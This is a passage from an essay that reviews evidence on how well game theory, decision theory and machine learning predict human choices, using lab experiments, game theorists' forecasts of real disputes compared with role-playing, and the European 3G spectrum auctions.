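where each E is an average prediction error. The naive error comes from a crude rule, such as guessing at random. The best achievable error comes from a lookup table, which records what people did in each game and predicts that new people will do the same. A theory that does no better than the crude rule scores 0 per cent, and one that matches the table scores 100 per cent.

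They applied this to 23,137 choices in 486 games, each with three options per player. Players saw each game for the first time and learned nothing about their results until the end. Guessing at random is wrong two-thirds of the time. The table below gives results for the cognitive hierarchy model in three overlapping sets of games.

| Games | Model wrong | Lookup table wrong | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
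| No option is always worse than another | 49% | 41% | 68% |
| The outcome with the highest joint payoff is one that level-k players would not reach, and it pays much more | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| The level-1 option does far better than the others against random play | 28% | 27% | 97% |

Fudenberg and colleagues could adjust τ, but over a range of values this made no difference in these games. The task was to predict the most likely choice, and the model's prediction was the level-1 choice in every game. A forecaster could therefore have produced all of these figures by predicting the choice with the highest expected payoff against an opponent who picks at random. That rule requires only elementary decision theory, and it captures at least two-thirds of what is predictable in each set.

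One of their games shows what the rule leaves out. These are Row's payoffs, and Column faces the same situation.

| Row's choice | Column chooses 1 | Column chooses 2 | Column chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 60 |

Against a random opponent, option 3 earns 63 on average, compared with 40 for option 1 and 33 for option 2. Level-1 players therefore choose 3. The best response to 3 is 1, and 1 is also the best response to itself, so level-2 players and everyone above them choose 1. But if both players choose 2, they get 80 each, more than they get from matching on any other option. Someone may choose 2 because they trust the other player or dislike exploiting people, and the model includes neither motive.

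Zhu and colleagues tested equilibrium itself on a larger scale. They generated 2,416 games with two options per player and collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in the United States. They define completeness differently, as how well a model predicts the share of people who choose each option, where 100 per cent means matching a neural network that they trained on the same kind of data with no game theory built in. Nash equilibrium scored 22 per cent. A model that combined one step of reasoning, quantal response noise and some dislike of risk scored 82 per cent.

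Equilibrium may score low partly because in many of these games it implies that everyone will choose the same option, and the scoring punishes that heavily if even a quarter of people do something else. Allowing for errors would recover some of the loss before anyone measured how large the errors are, but their sizes were still estimated from data. For example, nothing in game theory implies that people should expect their opponents to respond to payoffs far less sharply than they do themselves. Yet in a fitted model with two steps of reasoning, the average η, which measures how sharply players respond, was about 9 for the players themselves and about 1 for what they expected of their opponents.

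The gap between formal theory and the theory that psychologists and economists built from observation is wider for choices that involve no opponent. Fudenberg and colleagues used 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who gave the sure amount they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries. The crude rule predicted that this amount would equal the lottery's average payout. Expected utility, the standard model in decision theory, was only 11 per cent complete, while cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, was 95 per cent complete. Prospect theory assumes that people may treat gains and losses differently and distort probabilities. With the parameters that best fit these students, a 5 per cent chance of a prize gets a weight of about 10 per cent in their decisions, and a 95 per cent chance gets about 70 per cent.

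A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit almost anything, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that it describes people well. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a second measure, restrictiveness, which *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) pairs with completeness. To measure it, researchers invent patterns of behaviour and check how well the theory can fit them. If it fits them all easily, it rules out very little, and its success with real people is less impressive. Fudenberg and colleagues say that the Zurich data alone can't show whether prospect theory scores well because it is right about people or because it is flexible.

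The usual completeness measure overstates how well a theory would predict for someone with no data, because it gives each theory its best-fitting parameters, which nobody can find without observing people. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, which scores the whole range of predictions that a theory allows. The two scores differ when many of those predictions lie far from the best one. For example, prospect theory with unknown parameters allows people either to overweight small chances or to underweight them. Someone who knew only the formula would not know which of these the students in Zurich did.

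### Carrying a forecast into a new setting

A lookup table of past choices can't predict what people will choose in a game that nobody has played. If formal theory helps anywhere, it should help a forecaster who has seen people in one setting and has to predict their choices in another.

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested this with lotteries. They used data on 44 groups of people from 14 earlier papers to compare expected utility and prospect theory with two machine learning methods that assume nothing about how people value risk. When they trained and tested each method on the same group, both machine learning methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The margins were small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times that of a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees) and expected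 utility's averaging 1.21 times.

They then trained each method on one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the lowest error any of the methods could reach when fitted directly to the new group. The middle 90 per cent of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both could transfer almost perfectly, but the random forest did much worse when it transferred badly.

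An example from the paper shows why. Suppose a method is fitted to a single observation, that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3, and is then used to predict how they value a lottery that pays $20 one time in ten and $10 otherwise. A simple decision tree predicts $3 again, although nobody could win less than $10. Under expected utility theory, the values of both lotteries depend on how much people dislike risk, so the first value can be used to estimate that dislike and predict the second, at just under $11.

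The economic models transferred no better than machine learning among thirty of the groups, which came from a study that offered people in different countries almost exactly the same lotteries. Theory's advantage was evidently in predicting choices about unfamiliar lotteries rather than the choices of unfamiliar people. The gap also narrowed when Andrews and colleagues trained on three groups instead of one, as one would expect if theory partly substitutes for data. Valuing a lottery involves no opponent, so the result may not carry over to bargaining or bluffing.

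A few leaked observations of human choices would be more useful to a science-only AI that knows decision theory than to one that doesn't, because the theory would let it extend them to situations it had never seen. But it would not learn from the theory that people in another country, or in another mood, respond differently to the same offer.

### Combining theory with machine learning

Forecasters get the strongest results by using both theory and data. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes an open competition to predict how people choose between two gambles. Contestants could study choices in 210 problems and then predicted the average choices in 60 new ones, which the organisers published only after the deadline. Some problems gave people feedback, and some concealed the odds. Twenty teams submitted models.

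The organisers scored each model by its equivalent number of observations. A score of 20 means that the model predicts the next person's choice about as well as the average choice of 20 other people facing the same problem. The winner, a machine learning method that used both the predictions and the components of a psychological model as inputs, scored 23.7. A purely psychological model came second with 22.7, which was too close to be clearly worse. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th with 15.2.

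That result seems to strongly support theory, though hardly the kind found in a textbook on rational choice. Both leading entries relied on a model called BEAST, short for "best estimate and sampling tools". *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) describes BEAST as scoring each gamble by adding an estimate of its average payout, the average of one to three outcomes that the person brings to mind, and random noise. The imagined outcomes may follow the true odds, or they may be biased, for instance by treating all outcomes as equally likely or by focusing on the worst one. BEAST's designers drew these biases from research on how people and animals learn from experience.

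Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST with older models on the problems where people knew the odds and got no feedback. BEAST scored 15.2, and prospect theory with added noise scored 7.2. Without noise, prospect theory scored only about 1, which made it roughly as informative as watching a single person. The difference between the two versions again suggests how much accuracy a forecaster loses by predicting that people will be consistent. These results also suggest caution about the 95 per cent figure from Zurich, because prospect theory looked nearly complete there but did much worse on a wider range of gambles.

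*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) reports that combinations of BEAST and machine learning have given the best results on the largest collections of choices between numerically described gambles. Plonsky and colleagues found a similar benefit in two sets of games in which players move in turn. In both sets, a model that included the psychological theory's predictions as well as its ingredients beat the theory alone.

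Zhu and colleagues combined the two differently. They kept the structure of their game-theoretic model and let neural networks set its parameters separately for each game. When they fixed players at two steps of reasoning but let the amount of noise vary, completeness rose to 96 per cent. Letting the number of steps vary as well added only one percentage point. This is rather encouraging for formal theory. Once the noise is set for each game, a model in which players form a belief about the opponent and roughly maximise expected utility describes people's choices almost as well as a network with no such structure.

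The researchers then looked for what makes people's choices noisier in some games than in others. People respond less reliably when the equilibrium takes more steps to reach, when comparing the two options involves awkward trade-offs, and when the payoffs vary a lot or treat the players unequally. The researchers built an index of difficulty from these features and tested it on 500 new games with about 1,000 new people. People took longer and felt less sure of their choices in games that scored higher on the index, though the correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24.

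Anyone can compute this index from the payoffs alone, so a science-only AI that had the formula could estimate where people are likely to make mistakes in a game it had never seen them play. It might even guess that harder problems produce more mistakes. It would have much more trouble guessing the weight of each feature, which Zhu and colleagues set by fitting tens of thousands of human choices. They also warn that people outside the laboratory often face uncertain outcomes and don't know what their opponents intend or can do. In those situations, a table of payoffs leaves out much of the problem.

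### Simple games, adequate stakes and time to learn

The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks that critics test game theory in conditions where it shouldn't be expected to work. In *Does Game Theory Work?* (2007), he defends equilibrium as a prediction when the game is simple, the incentives are adequate, and the players have enough time to learn by trial and error. On this view, people learn to reach equilibrium without knowing the mathematics, just as they learn to ride a bicycle without knowing physics.

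Much of the evidence against equilibrium falls outside these conditions. Zhu and colleagues had people play 20 different games against 20 different opponents, with no feedback between games and a bonus of at most 50 cents. Players in the completeness study had no chance to learn either. Both studies tested how people play a game the first time, so the score of 22 per cent can't be assumed to hold for experienced traders or bidders.

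Equilibrium predictions often become more accurate when people have time to learn. In Nagel's experiment the guesses fell towards 0 as the same group repeated the game. Camerer describes an experiment in which Amnon Rapoport and colleagues had people repeatedly play a market-entry game like Camerer and Lovallo's, but without the rankings. The players couldn't talk to each other, but they learned after each round how many had entered. The number of entrants settled close to the market's capacity, as equilibrium predicts.

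In both cases, though, a forecaster who had watched the last few rounds could have done well without any theory. The theory is most useful before the first round or just after someone changes the rules. A theorist who hears that the market now has room for eight firms instead of four can say roughly where entry will settle, while someone who has only watched the old market has to wait for new rounds. The theorist still can't say how long that will take or what people will do in the meantime. In the guessing game, for example, a player who guesses 0 from the start loses the early rounds.

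Experience doesn't always lead to equilibrium either. In the game of chicken, each of two players can dare or back down. A player does best by daring when the other backs down, but if both dare, both lose heavily. The stable outcomes are the two in which one player dares and the other backs down. Camerer reports that only 12 per cent of observations in the second half of one experiment matched either of these. Outcomes where both backed down or both dared were five times as common, as Rabin's model of kindness and resentment would predict.

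Binmore's defenders can reply that these players may have been in equilibrium, because they cared about being treated decently as well as about the money. If so, meeting the three conditions is not enough for a forecaster who doesn't know what the players want.

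## Game theorists tested as players and as forecasters

If formal agent theory makes people better at predicting others, professional game theorists should be the clearest examples. Researchers have asked them to play games against each other for money and to forecast how strangers would settle real disputes.

### Fifty-one experts in the traveler's dilemma

In 2002, researchers at the University of Hohenheim invited members of the Game Theory Society to play Basu's original game, with claims from 2 to 100 and a bonus of 2. Each of the 51 entrants submitted one strategy to use against all the others, either a single number or several numbers with a probability for each. The researchers also asked the entrants what average strategy they expected from their opponents (Becker, Carter and Naeve, 2005, *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*). One entrant, drawn at random, would receive $20 times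 their average payoff.

Very few entrants expected the equilibrium and played it. According to Scientific American, 45 of them submitted a single number. Three of these wrote 2, ten wrote 100, and 23 wrote a number from 95 to 99. The entrant who won the draw had averaged $85 and received 20 times that, $1,700. If one of the three who wrote 2 had won, the prize would have been less than $80, because a claim of 2 never earns more than $4.

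Game theorists can presumably follow the argument for 2, so bad reasoning is unlikely to explain their high claims. Basu thinks most of them correctly expected their peers to write numbers in the high 90s, which made a similar number the best reply. The ten who wrote 100 are harder to explain, because no belief about the other players makes 100 the most profitable claim. Basu suggests that many people don't like to let down a fellow traveller for one more dollar.

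Becker and his colleagues propose treating the experiment as a game of incomplete information, in which players don't know what kind of opponent they face. In a simplified version, everyone knows that a fifth of the players will always write 100. If all the others wrote 2, they would average $2.40, and any one of them could raise that to $20.20 by switching to 99, so writing 2 is no longer an equilibrium for them. In one equilibrium, they instead spread their claims over the numbers from 94 to 99 and average about $95.60. Those who always write 100 earn only about 40 cents less. Becker and his colleagues found that most of the strategies the experts chose could occur in equilibria of their incomplete-information game, but that a claim of 2 could not.

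The mathematics therefore predicts well once it includes the single fact that some people will cooperate. The exact share hardly matters, because in the earlier calculation for Lucy, slightly more than 2 per cent was enough to make 99 a better claim than 2. A reasoner who had never met anyone might well allow for that many exceptions.

But the experts had an advantage that such a reasoner would lack. They were predicting people with the same training as themselves, in a game many of them had probably discussed. Their success is weak evidence of how well they would predict people without that training, such as nurses.

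### Theorists in the guessing game

Theorists stay much closer to equilibrium when they have to guess two-thirds of the average. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared 17 runs of this game. Three were contests in the Financial Times, the Spanish business daily Expansión and the German science magazine Spektrum der Wissenschaft, with about 7,900 entries in total. The researchers estimated how many steps of reasoning people in each group had taken, and what share had reasoned all the way to the equilibrium at or near 0.

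| Group | Number of people | Share at or near equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Students in a laboratory | 86 | 0% |
| Students in class | 138 | 14% |
| Newspaper and magazine readers | 7,889 | 27% |
| Theorists | 146 | 55% |

The last group was less expert than its label suggests, because 54 of its 146 members were students taking a game theory course. The others were economists, mainly game theorists and experimenters.

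A guess near 0 would have lost all three public contests, where the winning numbers were about 13, 17 and 14.7. The theorists were guessing against each other, so they had reason to go lower than the public. But the researchers estimated that about a tenth of the theorists guessed more or less at random, and another 17 per cent took only one step of reasoning. If all 146 theorists had played in one group, the average would have been around 16 and the winning number between 10 and 12, so more than half of them would have guessed too low.

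The comments readers sent with their entries suggest how this happens. Nagel and colleagues looked at 50 comments from Spektrum readers who had worked out that repeated reasoning leads to 0. Of these, 21 submitted a number from 0 to 1. The other 29 guessed higher to allow for people who wouldn't reason as far, but 19 of them stayed below 10. At least 40 of the 50 therefore guessed well under the winning 14.7. They understood the game better than most entrants but did worse than someone who stopped after three steps of reasoning. The researchers attributed the lowest guesses to a false consensus, in which people assume that others reason as they do.

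A class of schoolchildren in Göttingen made the same mistake. They discovered for themselves that they could keep multiplying by two-thirds, then argued about how many of the magazine's readers would notice this too. One girl thought the readers were quite sophisticated, and the class submitted 0.0228623.

Twenty-one Spektrum readers mentioned trying the game on friends, relatives or school classes before entering. Half of them guessed between 12 and 17, compared with 14 per cent of all entrants. One reader ran an internet contest with 150 people, in which the winning number was 14.81, and then submitted 14.2, which came very close to winning. Readers who ran trials were probably more careful than average in other ways. Still, even a small trial showed them how far other people would carry the reasoning, which they couldn't deduce.

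### Forecasting six real disputes

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, noticed that hardly anyone had checked whether game theory helps people forecast real conflicts. Green's 2002 study used the nurses' strike and five other real disputes that participants were unlikely to recognise. In those five, artists wanted financial support from their government, an appliance maker wanted supermarkets to sell its goods, American football players demanded a share of their league's revenue, a steel company's managers argued over investing in new plants, and a drug company's board had to decide what to do about the drug Panalba.

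He compared three ways of forecasting. Everyone received the same description of a dispute and chose the outcome from the same list of possible decisions.

- Game theorists. Green wrote to 558 of them, mostly members of the Game Theory Society, and 21 sent back forecasts.
- Unaided judgement. People with no special knowledge, many of them students, read the description and picked the likeliest decision.
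- Role-playing. Each participant took one role, met the others in character, and negotiated until the group reached a decision or ran out of time. Green counted the group's decision as its forecast.

In the nurses' dispute, for example, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. If the sides hadn't agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help, because employment law had imposed a similar rule on the real negotiators. Of the 22 groups, 18 chose the settlement that the hospital and its nurses had reached.

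The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts. The chance column shows how often a random pick from the list would be correct.

| Dispute | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Steel investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
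| Panalba | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

Green concluded that game theorists forecast better than people using unaided judgement, though much worse than role-players. According to his statistical test, so large a lead over unaided judgement would arise by luck about one time in twenty-five. But the test treated the theorists' 99 forecasts as independent, although they came from only 21 people and concerned six disputes.

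Some of the theorists' forecasts were far off. Most of them expected the steel company to buy no new plants, but it bought two. A majority expected the supermarkets to agree to a short trial, but the supermarkets made a long-term commitment. Nearly nine in ten correctly foresaw that the football players would strike, but they split evenly between a short, a medium and a long strike, so a team owner who consulted them would not have known that most of the season was at risk. They did worse on the nurses' dispute than people who simply read the description and guessed, even though theory is supposed to bring some discipline to disputes of that sort.

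### The Panalba case

Nearly all of the game theorists' lead over unaided judgement comes from the Panalba dispute, where they beat it by 50 percentage points. Their gains and losses on the other five disputes almost cancel out.

Panalba differs from the other disputes because the company's opponents were its customers, who weren't present, so the board could choose a policy without negotiating with anyone. The economist Herbert Gintis had argued that people act like self-interested maximisers in anonymous markets but behave quite differently face to face. Green thinks this may explain the result. The board put its own interests first, as game theorists usually assume people will, and the game theorists were right when two-thirds of ordinary forecasters were wrong.

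The result still gives little support to game theory itself. If nobody is going to respond to the board's decision, a forecaster can predict it by asking which option pays best, and that requires only decision theory or ordinary economics. The result does suggest that a forecaster who knew no psychology and assumed self-interest could sometimes beat ordinary people, who may expect a company to behave better than it does.

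The forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong recalculated the averages without the Panalba dispute in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002). Game theorists were then right 28 per cent of the time and unaided judges 27 per cent, while chance would give 28 per cent. Role-players were right 61 per cent of the time. He then dropped each of the other five disputes in turn, and the role-players' lead over the theorists hardly changed.

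Dropping a case after seeing the results is usually suspect, and Panalba was the only dispute in which the theorists beat the role-players. Armstrong was not neutral either. He had advocated role-playing for years, had supplied four of the six disputes and much of the data, and had promised Green that the journal would accept his paper if he addressed the reviewers' concerns. But Armstrong had already written, before Green's study appeared, that role-playing is most suitable where the parties interact. The nearly identical scores of theorists and unaided judges on the remaining disputes also don't particularly help his case for role-playing.

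### Why acting out a dispute helps

Researchers now call Green's version of role-playing "simulated interaction" because people act out the exchanges between the parties. It works surprisingly well, given that most of the role-players were students who knew nothing about steel or nursing, and that the game theorists had read the same descriptions of every role.

Part of the explanation may be that a role changes how someone sees the facts. Green describes an experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, who gave people identical papers about a lawsuit, assigned half to act for the complainant and half for the defendant, and asked them all to estimate a fair judgement. Each group interpreted the papers in ways that suited its own side. This would bias a lawyer's forecast, but it makes a simulation more realistic, because the real parties have the same bias.

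Armstrong and a colleague, Philip Hutcherson, found that giving role descriptions to people who were only judging a dispute did not improve their forecasts, so knowing about the roles doesn't seem to be enough. The benefit apparently comes from having two people with different loyalties respond to each other. For example, one might make an offer that offends the other, and the meeting then takes a course that neither would have predicted.

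Armstrong gives a case in which role-playing would have helped his own profession. An institute of forecasters was negotiating royalties with the publisher of its journal. Unaided judges put the chance of a cancelled contract at 12 per cent, and role-players put it at 42 per cent. The two sides did cancel the contract, at substantial cost to both. The role-players still found an agreement more likely, but a negotiator who had seen their figure would have taken the risk of cancellation more seriously.

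These results are rather discouraging for the idea that formal theory converts into practical skill. The method that worked best had people play the roles, and it needed no theory of how they would behave. A science-only AI can't do this because it has no human reactions to bring to the roles. An AI with a good model of people might be able to simulate both sides of a dispute by itself.

### Disputes chosen to suit the theorists

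Critics suggested that Green had picked the wrong kind of conflict, because game theorists might forecast some kinds better than others. In the same journal, Ido Erev, Alvin Roth and two colleagues made this point, and the forecasting researcher Paul Goodwin made it separately.

Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, tried to answer this objection. He looked for studies of game theorists' predictions about real conflicts and worked out which types of conflict the game theorists preferred. These were civil unrest, established firms' responses to a new competitor, the sharing of a common resource, and rivalry between a few parties who know each other well and will keep dealing with each other. He too left out Panalba, then added three disputes to the remaining five.

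One conflict was a takeover fight between two American telephone companies. Another was a quarrel between an employee and her manager over her pay grade. In the third, from 1975, Syria had dammed the Euphrates and was filling the reservoir. This reduced the water reaching Iraq, and both countries were massing troops on their border.

| New dispute | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
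|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Euphrates water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |

The theorists averaged 39 per cent correct on these three disputes, up from 26 per cent on the earlier five, where Green had corrected one of their scores downwards. But only seven or eight theorists forecast each of these three, and all seven who forecast the takeover were wrong. Across all eight disputes, game theorists and unaided judges were each right 31 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for forecasts from simulated interaction.

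Few people would have expected this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people, including business academics, police educators and conflict managers, how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guesses were 50 per cent for game theorists, 40 per cent for simulated interaction and 30 per cent for unaided novices.

A forecast can be useful without being exactly right. For example, a steel plant's suppliers would have benefited somewhat from a forecast that the company would buy one new plant, even though it bought two. So Green had five people rate each possible decision from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast. The theorists' forecasts averaged 4.3, and forecasts from simulated interaction averaged 6.6. Picking decisions at random would have averaged 4.1.

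Consulting several theorists at once would not have helped much. Their most common forecast was right for three of the eight disputes, while the most common result of simulated interaction was right for seven. Taking the most popular answer removes random errors but can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

### Were the disputes a fair sample?

Eight disputes are still very few, and Green admits that he can't show they are representative. Erev, Roth and colleagues note in later work that a single well-chosen example can prove that people don't always reach equilibrium quickly. But a few examples can't show how often a theory goes wrong unless they were picked so that ordinary cases had a fair chance of appearing.

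In the artists and supermarkets disputes, unaided judges were right only 5 per cent of the time, far below chance. Ignorance alone would not make people do that badly, so the obvious answer must have been wrong in both cases, perhaps because journalists and textbook writers are more likely to pick disputes with surprising endings. A selection of surprising cases would make any forecaster who relies on general principles look worse than usual.

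Armstrong considered this possibility and compared the disputes that unaided judges found easy with those they found hard. Role-playing removed about half of the judges' errors in both groups. Green made a similar comparison for game theorists using the eight disputes, and role-playing again helped about equally with easy and hard ones. These checks make it unlikely that role-playing's lead depends on odd cases. They don't show whether game theorists would beat ordinary people on a typical dispute, and the 39 per cent on the new cases leaves that possible.

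The economist Gary Bolton raised a different objection. According to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability (2016)*, a blog post that summarises the debate, he argued that role-playing itself depends on game theory, because designing a role-play requires it. The designer does have to decide who the players are and what they can choose, which are the first items on Rubinstein's list of what a modeller must specify. But the theorists and the unaided judges received the same roles and options as the role-players, so any theory in the design helped all three groups equally. Green also seems to have designed the role-plays mostly by reading news reports and talking to the people involved. Bolton later supplied forecasts for the follow-up study.

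### What counts as using game theory

Perhaps the theorists in these studies were not using game theory. Ten theorists who declined to take part in the first study told Green that applying game theory to his disputes was inappropriate or that he had given them too little information. Participants spent about 40 minutes on each dispute, including ten minutes reading, which isn't long enough to estimate what a union's leaders and members each want and then solve the resulting game.

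Green asked the theorists how they reached each forecast, and five economics students rated the replies from 0 to 10 for signs of game theory. The average was 2.6 for showing knowledge of the theory and 2.2 for applying it. Forecasts whose explanations scored at least 3 for knowledge were right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the rest. The difference favours the theory but could easily be due to chance. Forecasts rated higher for applying the theory were right 42 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the rest, and the students often disagreed about those ratings.

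Armstrong replies that the study addressed a practical question. A manager who hires a game theorist relies on what that person does with the problem, so a theory that experts can't match to a dispute doesn't help the manager, even if it might have worked in principle. He also thinks the design favoured the theorists, since they had volunteered, knew that Green would publish their names, and wanted their subject to do well. This is a fair defence of the study as a test of experts, but not as a test of the mathematics. Green concedes in the follow-up that nobody has formally tested game theory itself, because he has no evidence that any of the theorists built a formal model. He suggests a new study that would require theorists to build one.

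This concession matters more to someone asking about a capable AI than to a manager. A theorist with half an hour to spare may fall back on intuition, whereas an AI could write a formal model of every dispute and solve it under thousands of different assumptions. It would still have to choose among those assumptions without knowing, for example, how angry the nurses are, because that isn't in the description of the dispute.

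The studies also lacked a suitable comparison group, since the theorists were mostly professionals while the unaided judges were mostly students. Armstrong proposes giving the same disputes to several hundred adults who have similar backgrounds to the theorists but no training in game theory, and using the forecasts of those keen enough to reply. If they did as well as the theorists, any advantage over students would be due to age and experience. This comparison would isolate what theory adds to ordinary social knowledge, and is the closest a study of human experts could come to measuring how well theory converts into practical skill.

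In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) replied that his critics had not undermined his preference for role-playing. He also suggested that other uses of game theory, such as generating ideas for strategy, may be ill founded if the theory can't forecast. That seems too strong, since the earlier calculation about the nurses' strike helps an adviser decide what to find out even if it can't predict the result.

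### Formal models of real conflicts

A few researchers have applied formal models to real conflicts, and some report success. When Green asked game theorists for evidence that their methods predict real conflicts, Steven Brams cited his work with Jeffrey Togman on Northern Ireland and said their predictions had mostly proved correct. A. F. K. Organski used game theory and decision theory to forecast the outcome of negotiations over Jerusalem, in a book that also claims the method is accurate.

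These claims are hard to assess because the forecasters are judging their own forecasts. Political forecasts are often conditional or loosely worded, so a forecaster can usually find a reading that fits what happened. Green avoided this by making everyone choose from a fixed list of options, but his five raters thought no option fully matched the real outcome in three of the eight disputes.

Studies of business competition provide somewhat better evidence. Pankaj Ghemawat and Anita McGahan examined price competition in the electricity industry and found that game-theoretic models explained historical data better than an analysis that ignored strategy. They thought such models would forecast best where a few firms know each other well and compete repeatedly. A team led by Thomas Gruca modelled how established firms respond to a new competitor. The team reported that its model matched firms'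 behaviour in more situations than a rival model did, but didn't say how many.

Companies are less likely than nurses to take offence, and competition tends to remove firms that misjudge their interests. The modellers also had industry data, so their results show that theory can organise what is known about a market, but not what it could do without that knowledge.

### More theory, more experience

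Game theorists with more experience were generally no better at forecasting in Green's studies, which is some evidence against the idea that knowing more theory improves forecasts. In the first study, theorists with less than five years' experience were right 39 per cent of the time, those with five to ten years 40 per cent, and those with more than ten years 33 per cent. In the follow-up, those with less than five years were right 38 per cent of the time and the rest 29 per cent. Theorists who spent longer on a dispute didn't do noticeably better either.

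These comparisons are all between people who already knew the basics. Most of the benefit may come from the first few ideas, such as working out what each side loses if talks fail, in which case another ten years of studying theory would add little. But then the theorists as a group should have beaten the students, and they did not do so on disputes with interaction.

The results for students are no more encouraging. In the traveler's dilemma, Rubinstein's game theory students chose the losing equilibrium claim more often than audiences at his public lectures did. In Nagel's comparison, undergraduates on a game theory course in Bonn had three weeks to think about the guessing game, and about half chose a number at or close to 0. Claudia Keser and Roy Gardner had students with experience of game theory share a common resource in an experiment they expected to favour the Nash equilibrium, but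 the equilibrium failed to predict what the students did. Even people who have learned the theory, then, don't reliably behave as it prescribes.

A theorist predicting whether trained players will follow their training can therefore be wrong in either direction. Students may write the equilibrium claim even when it loses them money, and professionals may ignore it when they expect their colleagues to do the same. The theorist has to know something about the group to tell which will happen.

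Experience of other conflicts seems more useful than theory if people draw on it systematically. Armstrong suggested asking experts to think of similar past disputes, compare them with the new one in a structured way, and base the forecast on how the old ones ended. Experts who later did this for the same eight disputes were right 45 per cent of the time. Experts who relied on unaided judgement were right about a third of the time, roughly as often as the game theorists.

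## Game theory at work in auctions, matching and security

The disputes Green studied had few fixed rules, so forecasters had to guess what the parties could do as well as what they wanted. People who think game theory is useful in practice usually cite cases where somebody writes the rules in advance. For example, governments auction radio spectrum under rules that economists helped to draft, a computer program assigns American medical graduates to hospitals, and security agencies randomise their patrols.

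### The British and Dutch spectrum auctions

In 2000 and 2001, several European governments auctioned licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phone networks, and very similar spectrum sold at very different prices. In *How (Not) to Run Auctions*, Klemperer (2001) attributes much of the difference to the auction rules. He was the principal auction theorist advising the British government, so he is partly judging his own work.

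| Sale | Licences | Bidders | Euros raised per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, spring 2000 | 5 | 13 | 650 |
| Netherlands, July 2000 | 5 | 6 | 170 |
| Germany, summer 2000 | 4 to 6 | 7 | 615 |
| Italy, October 2000 | 5 | 6 | 240 |
| Austria, November 2000 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 100 |
| Switzerland, late 2000 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Denmark, September 2001 | 4 | 5 | 95 |

Britain and the Netherlands both used an ascending auction, in which bidders raise the price until nobody will go higher. Each bidder could win only one licence. Britain had four established mobile operators, so at least one of its five licences had to go to a newcomer. Nobody knew which newcomer was strongest, and nine of them entered.

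The Dutch government copied the British rules, but the Netherlands had five established operators for its five licences. These firms already had customers and networks, so they could afford to top a newcomer's bid, and newcomers had little reason to spend money on competing. The strongest newcomers made deals with Dutch operators instead. Versatel, a weak newcomer, bid but gave up after one of the operators, Telfort, threatened to sue it for damages if it continued. The auction took 306 rounds, according to the economist Eric van Damme. It raised less than 3 billion euros, though the government had forecast almost 10 billion.

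The Dutch government had based its forecast on the British auction, so it had recent data on what mobile operators would pay for almost the same thing. The forecast was still wrong by a factor of more than three, because fewer firms had a reason to compete. Klemperer had warned of this, and the Dutch press quoted his warning before the auction. This is better evidence for theory than most success stories, because he made the prediction publicly and in advance. Apart from the rules, his prediction depended mainly on the number of established operators, which anyone could look up.

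Germany's auction raised 615 euros per person a few weeks later, so fading enthusiasm for 3G during 2000 can't explain the Dutch result. Dutch competition policy may be partly to blame, because a stricter regulator could have stopped strong foreign firms from partnering with local ones.

### Entry, collusion and local detail

Klemperer thinks sealed bids would have worked better in the Netherlands. In a sealed-bid auction, a strong firm doesn't know what bid it has to beat, and it may bid low in the hope of a larger profit. A weaker firm therefore has some chance of winning and more reason to enter. Britain had planned to use sealed bids in the final stage if it could offer only four licences. Denmark, with four operators and four licences, used sealed bids in 2001. A newcomer won a licence, and the auction raised almost twice what most analysts expected, although the market for 3G had collapsed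 by then.

Ascending auctions also let firms communicate through their bids. In *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002), Klemperer describes a 1999 German sale of ten spectrum blocks, in which each new bid had to exceed the last by at least 10 per cent. One firm, Mannesmann, opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Its rival T-Mobil noticed that 18.18 plus 10 per cent is about 20, so it bid 20 million on the first five blocks and did not bid on the others. The auction ended after two rounds, with the firms sharing the spectrum at the same low price. A stranger to both companies might have found this focal point, because the clue was arithmetical.

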